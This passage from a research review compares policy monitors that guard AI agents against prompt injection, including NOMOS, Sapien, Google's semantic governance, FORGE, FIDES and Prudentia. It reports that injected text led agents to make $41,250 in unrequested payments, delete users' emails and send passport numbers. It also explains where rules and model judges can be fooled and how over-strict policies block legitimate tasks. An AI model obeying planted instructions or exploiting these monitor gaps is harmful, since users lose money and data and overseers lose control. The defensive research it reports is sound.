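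The three rules worked well against the attacks they were meant to stop. Yu and colleagues ran 432 combinations of task and attack with the rules in place. In 183 of them, the agent proposed a call containing the attacker's account number or password, and NOMOS blocked every such call. Without NOMOS, 46.5% of the standard attacks and 34.7% of the adaptive ones succeeded. The agent in these tests ran Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B. NOMOS also stopped every banking attack when the agent ran Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

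The argument limits how many rules are needed, but it doesn't show that their conditions separate harmful calls from legitimate ones. The agents in these tests also made harmful calls that met every condition. In each case in the next table, the evidence that satisfied the rule wasn't enough to establish the user's intent.

| What the rule accepted | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The recipient was in the transaction history | Made payments the attack had prompted to known recipients, in 8 of 288 standard attack runs with Gemma and 11 of 140 with Llama |
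| The user had asked for some change | Deleted 37 of the user's emails across eight Llama runs, although the user hadn't asked for this |
| The user had named the email address | Sent the user's passport and credit card numbers to that address in one Llama run |
| The file's number appeared in the user's request | Deleted files 1 and 2 in two Llama runs, although the numbers only marked items in the user's list |

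The Llama agent's payments came to $41,250 in simulated money, including $40,000 sent in four payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo counted none of these payments as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker's account. The 0% attack success rate in banking is therefore correct by the benchmark's definition, even though the attacks caused the agent to spend money without the user's agreement.

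Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they haven't tested it. One way to do this is to write a policy for each task, as in Sapien. For the task where the user only asked a question, the policy could leave out the payment tool.

The rule about recipients also depends on the transaction history being a reliable list of people the user deals with. It may not be reliable if a stranger can get onto the list by paying the user. AgentDojo's attacks can change text in existing records but can't create new ones, so the tests don't measure this weakness. Yu and colleagues recommend considering whether the user sent or received the money and how recent the transaction was, or asking the user to confirm the recipient.

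In the travel tasks, four of the five attacks that succeeded against the Gemma agent only made it recommend a particular place. The fifth created a calendar event that the user hadn't requested. The rule allowed the call because it checked only whether the user had asked for some change, and this user had asked the agent to send an email. A stricter rule that checked the event's title would have blocked the call. But no rule about origin would catch the altered interview result in Toolathlon if the agent wrote it to the file the user had named.

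### Narrow questions for a model

Judging whether a summary is accurate usually requires a person or a language model. Sapien's policies can include semantic predicates, which are yes-or-no questions answered by a model. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file called notes.md and email the summary to Alice. Ordinary code can check that the agent has read the file, sends only one email and addresses it to Alice. A semantic predicate can then have a model compare the proposed email with the file and judge whether it is a faithful summary.

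The model receives only these two texts, not everything the agent has read, so an attacker has fewer places to put an instruction aimed at the model, though the file may still contain one. If the model wrongly answers no, a legitimate email is blocked. If it wrongly answers yes, the other conditions still apply, so the agent can send Alice a bad summary but can't send her a second email or write to anyone else. A semantic predicate used this way can only tighten the policy, because even a wrong yes gives the agent no permissions it wouldn't have had without the check.

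The effect of a model's wrong judgment depends on how the policy combines its conditions. If the policy's author removed the fixed limit on recipients and relied on the model to decide whether each address was suitable, a mistaken approval could let the email go to anyone. Sapien instructs the policy generator to prefer ordinary code and use a model only for what code can't check.

The security test assumes that every semantic predicate returns yes, so Sapien's block rates don't show how many attacks these checks would stop. The semantic checks added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to the average AgentDojo task, while the deterministic checks took less than a millisecond per step. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable for an email that somebody will act on.

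An accurate check also needs a reliable source. If an attacker has put the wrong delivery date on the supplier's page and the summary repeats it, the model could correctly answer that the summary matches the page, and Ben would still receive the wrong date.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google gives a model a broader role in its semantic governance policies, a preview feature for companies that run agents on its Gemini platform. An administrator writes rules in ordinary English, and Google Cloud says the system doesn't translate them into a policy language. A gateway intercepts the response from the agent's model and sends any proposed tool call to a policy engine, where another model judges it.

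The judge receives the user's request, the conversation history, the available tools and the company's rules. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial message that the agent can use to explain the refusal. The check against the user's request is on by default, but an administrator can turn it off.

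Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance agent. The company's rule permits the agent to send unreleased quarterly results only to example.com addresses until the earnings release. The report gives three cases:

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | The address is permitted |
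| Email them to an outside investor and copy a personal Gmail address | Deny | The company's rule forbids it |
| Delete drafts because of hidden text in a document | Deny | The user didn't ask for this |

In the third case, the check on the user's request covers an action that the rule about addresses doesn't, because deleting a draft sends no data anywhere. But the three cases are illustrations, and neither Google Cloud nor Help Net Security gives a measured rate of blocked attacks. None of the cases tests sending false results to the controller, which would satisfy the rule about addresses. The judge might detect that the figures differ from those in the conversation, but it would have no correct figures to compare them with if the attacker had altered the only copy the agent read.

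Vague requests will probably be hard for this judge, as they are for Sapien. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a user asks an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". A planted instruction to forward every email to a stranger clearly goes beyond that request. It is less clear whether the user would want the agent to accept an invitation or delete a newsletter.

The judge receives the conversation history, so it may also read more of the attacker's text than Sapien's narrow checks do. If that history includes tool outputs, the planted text that misled the agent can reach the judge too. Google's existing access controls still apply, so a wrong approval can't give the agent new permissions. But it can let the agent misuse any permission the company gave it for other tasks, whereas Sapien would still limit the agent to the calls permitted for the current task.

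Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, acknowledges in Help Net Security's report that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. She recommends reviewing them in a dry run before enforcing them. She also suggests putting facts that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's instructions, because the judge decides from the conversation, those instructions and the rules. A dry run can reveal common mistakes, but the judge may still allow a call that it previously denied.

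Some of the rules in Google Cloud's documentation don't need a model's judgment. One sample rule accepts refunds of $80 or less, which ordinary code can check consistently by comparing two numbers. A model is more useful for rules like the one about unreleased results, which require recognising confidential figures in a freely worded email.

The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends in pieces as it generates them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* therefore requires agents to call their models without streaming. The administrator must also ensure the gateway's settings cover the request path of every model service the agents use.

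Yu and colleagues directly compared fixed rules with a model that reads the whole conversation. They built their own version of PolicyGuard, an earlier system in which a model checks every call that would change the airline's data. The agent completed 47.2% of airline tasks with this verifier and 47.6% with NOMOS's rules, a difference that could be due to chance. The verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations, and conversations were on average 74% longer with it than with the rules. When a locally run model did the verifying, the agent completed 16.0% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32.0% with the rules.

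These conversations didn't include planted attacks, so they provide little evidence of which method is harder to fool. But they show that a verifier's results can depend heavily on the model behind it. A company that replaces that model would have to test the verifier again, even if its written policies stayed the same.

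## Legitimate work that the rules block

A monitor that refuses harmful calls will also refuse some harmless ones that its rules don't distinguish from harmful ones. How much legitimate work it blocks depends heavily on what the rules test. Palumbo and colleagues measured the difference by having FORGE enforce two policies on the same agent and benchmark.

### Two policies under one monitor

They tested AgentDojo's built-in agent, using GPT-4o, on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times for each form of protection. In the runs below, the agent also had one of AgentDojo's simplest defences, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

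| Added protection | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 seconds |
| List of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 seconds |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 seconds |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 seconds |

Both FORGE policies stopped nearly every attack. The difference between 0.9% and 0.6% means little, since it reverses to 0.2% and 0.3% when blocked attempts are excluded. But the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under the other.

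The information-flow policy comes from FIDES. It blocks any consequential call once the conversation contains untrusted text, and any transfer of confidential data to someone not cleared to receive it. The provenance policy requires "anchored" destinations. Because it checks each argument instead of the whole conversation, it can allow a payment to an account number that the user typed, even after the agent has read an outsider's letter.

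The provenance policy can also handle some requests that don't name their target. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, ordinary code finds the largest file in the listing and checks that the agent has chosen it. At first, an agent could delete that file, list the folder again, and then delete the next largest. Palumbo and colleagues closed this loophole by refusing the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing in the conversation. The stricter rule would also refuse a correct deletion if somebody had added a larger file between two listings.

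Of the 485 ordinary runs for each policy, the information-flow policy blocked at least one call in 287, and the agent completed the task in only 10 of those. The provenance policy blocked a call in 151 runs, and the agent completed the task in 36 of those. Agents recovered far more often in FORGE's airline tests, where calls were usually blocked because the agent had skipped a step or misread a rule, which it could correct. An agent can't undo reading an untrusted document, because the document stays in the conversation.

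This comparison understates how well the full FIDES system performs, because FIDES avoids many of these refusals by hiding untrusted text behind variables, which the built-in agent can't do. The provenance policy may also perform better here than it would elsewhere, since Palumbo and colleagues wrote it with AgentDojo's tools in mind.

The Toolathlon tests showed that plain lists of allowed tools do much worse against attacks that use the task's own tools, although the list in the table seems to offer a good tradeoff.

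### How restrictive labels spread

The information-flow policy causes label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they block ordinary work. Because a conversation's label can only become more restrictive, an agent that reads an outside newsletter may be unable to make an unrelated payment later in the same conversation.

Agents that work together pass labels to one another along with their messages. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how much a better arrangement of agents can slow the spread of labels. They deliberately left out the other main remedy, relaxing labels through declassification.

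The simulation contains no language model. Each task is a randomly generated graph of tool calls, in which an edge means that one call needs another's result. The program distributes the calls at random among the agents and marks some of them as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call, or receives or relays a sensitive result, becomes sensitive for the rest of the task. The measure of lost utility is:

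utility loss = calls that introduce or carry a sensitive label ÷ all calls

The layout of the network matters because agents without a direct link have to send results through others. Suppose five agents form a ring, and the first reads a payroll file that the third needs. The result has to pass through an agent between them, and everything that agent does afterwards counts as sensitive, even though it never needed the file. If every agent is linked to every other, the first can send the result straight to the third.

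Gregory and colleagues compared ten networks of five working agents on tasks of 20 calls, including an ideal network with exactly the links each task needed. With four sensitive calls per task, a star, in which all messages pass through a central agent, lost about 5 percentage points more utility than the ideal, a hierarchy about 4 and a ring about 3. A fully connected network did as well as the ideal.

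Across the nine fixed networks, denser networks tended to lose less utility. The rank correlation between density (the share of possible links that a network has) and utility loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always lost less. But a denser network also gives a company more links to monitor. Connecting every pair of agents takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20.

Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's separate memory confines some of the labels. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents, such as a single agent for all banking data, reduced it too. But even the ideal network lost utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers will also need safe ways to relax labels.

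The simulation's loss measure exaggerates how much work a monitor would stop. It counts every sensitive call as lost, although a policy might well allow an agent to read a confidential file or save a summary of it in a confidential folder. When half the calls in a task are sensitive from the start, no network can have a loss below 50%. The simulation is useful for comparing layouts, but it doesn't estimate how many tasks would fail in a working system.

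### When a policy guesses the task wrongly

Sapien avoids label creep because it writes a policy for each request instead of using labels. But it blocks legitimate work when the model that writes the policy guesses wrong about data it hasn't read. Tiffany and colleagues found that, depending on the model, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy. On 20 of Toolathlon's longer tasks, four models completed 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

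Most of the wrong guesses were small. A user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", and the policy required that exact name, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another user asked to change a "standing order" for rent. The bank had stored it as a one-time payment, so the model checking the request rejected the change. Other policies left out a tool the agent needed to read information.

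Coarser rules can block more legitimate work than finer ones. In the same tests, lists of allowed tools caused more failures than Sapien on Toolathlon. Because a list can't limit how the agent uses a tool, the model writing it often withheld sensitive tools as a precaution. In one AgentDojo task, the user told the agent to carry out a list of jobs in an email. The model left out the tool for sending email because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything, and the task failed when one of the jobs called for a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the jobs and then permitted a reply only to the sender.

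These losses are much smaller than the 21 points lost under FORGE's provenance policy, but the tests aren't comparable. Tiffany and colleagues used newer models, and Sapien completes some of its tasks by writing rules from text that an attacker may have edited.

Whether an agent recovered from a refusal depended on the task. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of refusals with a single retry. On AgentDojo, there were just 54 refusals in 388 runs, but agents made an allowed call after only 17 of them, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. The refused call was usually the one that would have completed the task, such as a change to a payment, and the agent had no other way to make the change.

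Sapien also makes the user wait while a model writes the policy:

| Average time per task | No policy | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range across four models | 12 to 62 seconds | 30 to 62 seconds | 66 to 144 seconds |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 548 seconds | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, about two thirds of the total. On Toolathlon, where tasks were much longer, it took 148 seconds. Filling a hole in the policy during a task took another 74 to 196 seconds. Sapien recovered some of this time on Toolathlon because the policy also showed the agent what to do next. On tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it made 19.9% fewer queries to its model with Sapien.

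A minute's wait for a policy may not bother anyone before a long research task, but few people would accept it before a one-line email. To shorten the wait, Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar requests, or letting the agent begin once the first part of its policy is ready.

An agent can complete some of the blocked work if the refusal helps it correct the action. In *Environment Steering*, the monitor returns the rule that the action broke, the relevant records and the sources the agent may use for a replacement value. Suppose a user asks to buy a shirt again, and an advertisement leads the agent to try to add diet pills to the basket. The monitor refuses and directs the agent to the user's order history. The agent must then write a database query that takes the product number from that history, and the monitor checks the result before anything reaches the basket.

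On AgentDyn, the benchmark with longer workflows, agents with this protection completed more tasks than unprotected agents, and no attack succeeded. However, a model wrote the policies for each task with hand-written examples to follow, and the researchers checked them. Policies for everyday requests wouldn't have these advantages.

### Counting the interruptions

A refusal doesn't have to end the task if a person can approve the call. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent would have to interrupt somebody. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that the policy won't permit without a person's agreement. They define two measures for a set of n tasks:

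human-in-the-loop load = the sum of v(τ) over the tasks completed

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) ÷ n

TCR@k is the task completion rate when at most k interventions are allowed per task. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes the first with no approvals, the second with one and the third with three, and it fails the fourth after asking five times. The load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%. With no limit on approvals, which Kolluri and colleagues write as TCR@∞, the rate is still 75%.

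The load leaves out the five requests in the failed task because Kolluri and colleagues reason that a person would notice the agent making no progress and stop it. An agent can therefore have a low load simply because it completes few tasks, so neither measure is much use without the other.

The two measures also reveal a flaw in how researchers usually report a policy's effect on task completion. They generally compare TCR@0, the share of tasks a guarded agent completes when nobody can approve a refused call, with TCR@∞, the share an unguarded agent completes. With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, a basic agent completed 62.5% of AgentDojo's tasks without limits and 35.5% with information-flow checks and no approvals. The policy seems to have reduced task completion by 27 percentage points.

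Many real agents do have limits, however. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, reads files on its own but asks the user before other tool calls. If the basic agent has to ask before every consequential call and nobody answers, it completes only 24.3% of the tasks. The information-flow checks raise this by 11 percentage points because they identify some consequential calls that can safely run without approval. When a person is available to approve calls, the agent completes 62.5% of the tasks with or without the checks, but the checks reduce the number of interventions from 48.2 to 32.4.

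The right comparison depends on what the company would do without a policy. If its staff already approve every payment and every email, a policy saves them work, but if its agent acts without asking anyone, the agent completes fewer tasks in exchange for protection. FORGE's drop from 83.7% to 62.5% is measured against an agent that acts without asking, so it overstates the loss for a company whose staff could approve the refused calls.

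### One endorsement or ten approvals

Prudentia is designed to interrupt people less often. Its planner has the policies and the conversation's current label, so it can avoid steps that would be refused. It can also request an endorsement, which is a person's decision to treat untrusted data as trusted.

Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential call, and a user asks Prudentia to do them all. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, Prudentia relabels it as trusted, the conversation stays trusted, and the agent can do all ten jobs with no interruption beyond the endorsement.

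The saving depends on the email containing only legitimate jobs. An attacker could have added an eleventh job, sending the customer list to an outside address.

| The email contains | User endorses the email | User approves each call |
|---|---|---|
| Ten genuine jobs | 1 interruption | 10 interruptions |
| Ten genuine jobs and a planted one | 1 interruption, after which the planted job runs unless the user spotted it | 11 interruptions, one of which names the outside address |

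With separate approvals, the user has another chance to catch the planted job when the agent proposes the call. Endorsing the email removes that chance, along with more protection than the user may realise. The planted job then counts as a trusted action, so the agent may send the customer list to a stranger who isn't allowed to read it.

Ten approvals are safer only if the user reads them, and someone who has just agreed to nine harmless calls may well agree to a harmful one. Endorsing a short list after reading it carefully once could be better, though endorsing a long email with jobs buried in the text could be dangerous. A company could combine the two by letting an endorsement cover routine jobs while still requiring approval for payments and new recipients.

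Often the agent can finish a task without interrupting the user. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia worked out that it would only have to show the user some text, so it read the untrusted descriptions without asking for an endorsement. This made the conversation untrusted, but the agent could still finish because the task required no more consequential calls.

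Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users do the equivalent for secrets, which would be to declare a confidential document public. They prefer to have the user approve each disclosure, because whether someone may share private information depends on who will receive it and why.

### Prudentia's gains over FIDES

The next table compares the two agents on AgentDojo without an attack. The load is the average number of interventions over a full set of 97 tasks.

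| Model | Completed without help, FIDES | Completed without help, Prudentia | Load, FIDES | Load, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The benefit grew with the model's ability to plan. With Prudentia, GPT-5 set to reason at length completed 15.6 percentage points more of the tasks without help than it did with FIDES, and needed less than a fifth as many interventions. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, did worse with Prudentia on both measures. With unlimited approvals, GPT-5 completed about the same share of tasks with either agent (80.0% with Prudentia and 78.9% with FIDES), so Prudentia mainly saved people's time.

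Prudentia uses more computing time than FIDES. With o4-mini, a banking task took an average of 7.9 turns with Prudentia and 3.4 with FIDES, partly because Prudentia's planner has to justify each decision to reveal hidden text. With GPT-4o, the only model for which Kolluri and colleagues estimated prices, a task cost roughly twice as much with Prudentia, though still only 4 to 6 US cents. They hadn't tried to reduce these costs.

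No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the points at which each agent would have needed a person, and assumed that this person would approve legitimate calls and stop harmful ones. The load therefore measures how often an agent interrupts people, not how well they decide. An attacker can't stop Prudentia from requesting approval, because fixed checks trigger the request, but may be able to influence what the person reads before answering. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that each prompt should show the data's labels and origin, but leave the design of these prompts to later work.
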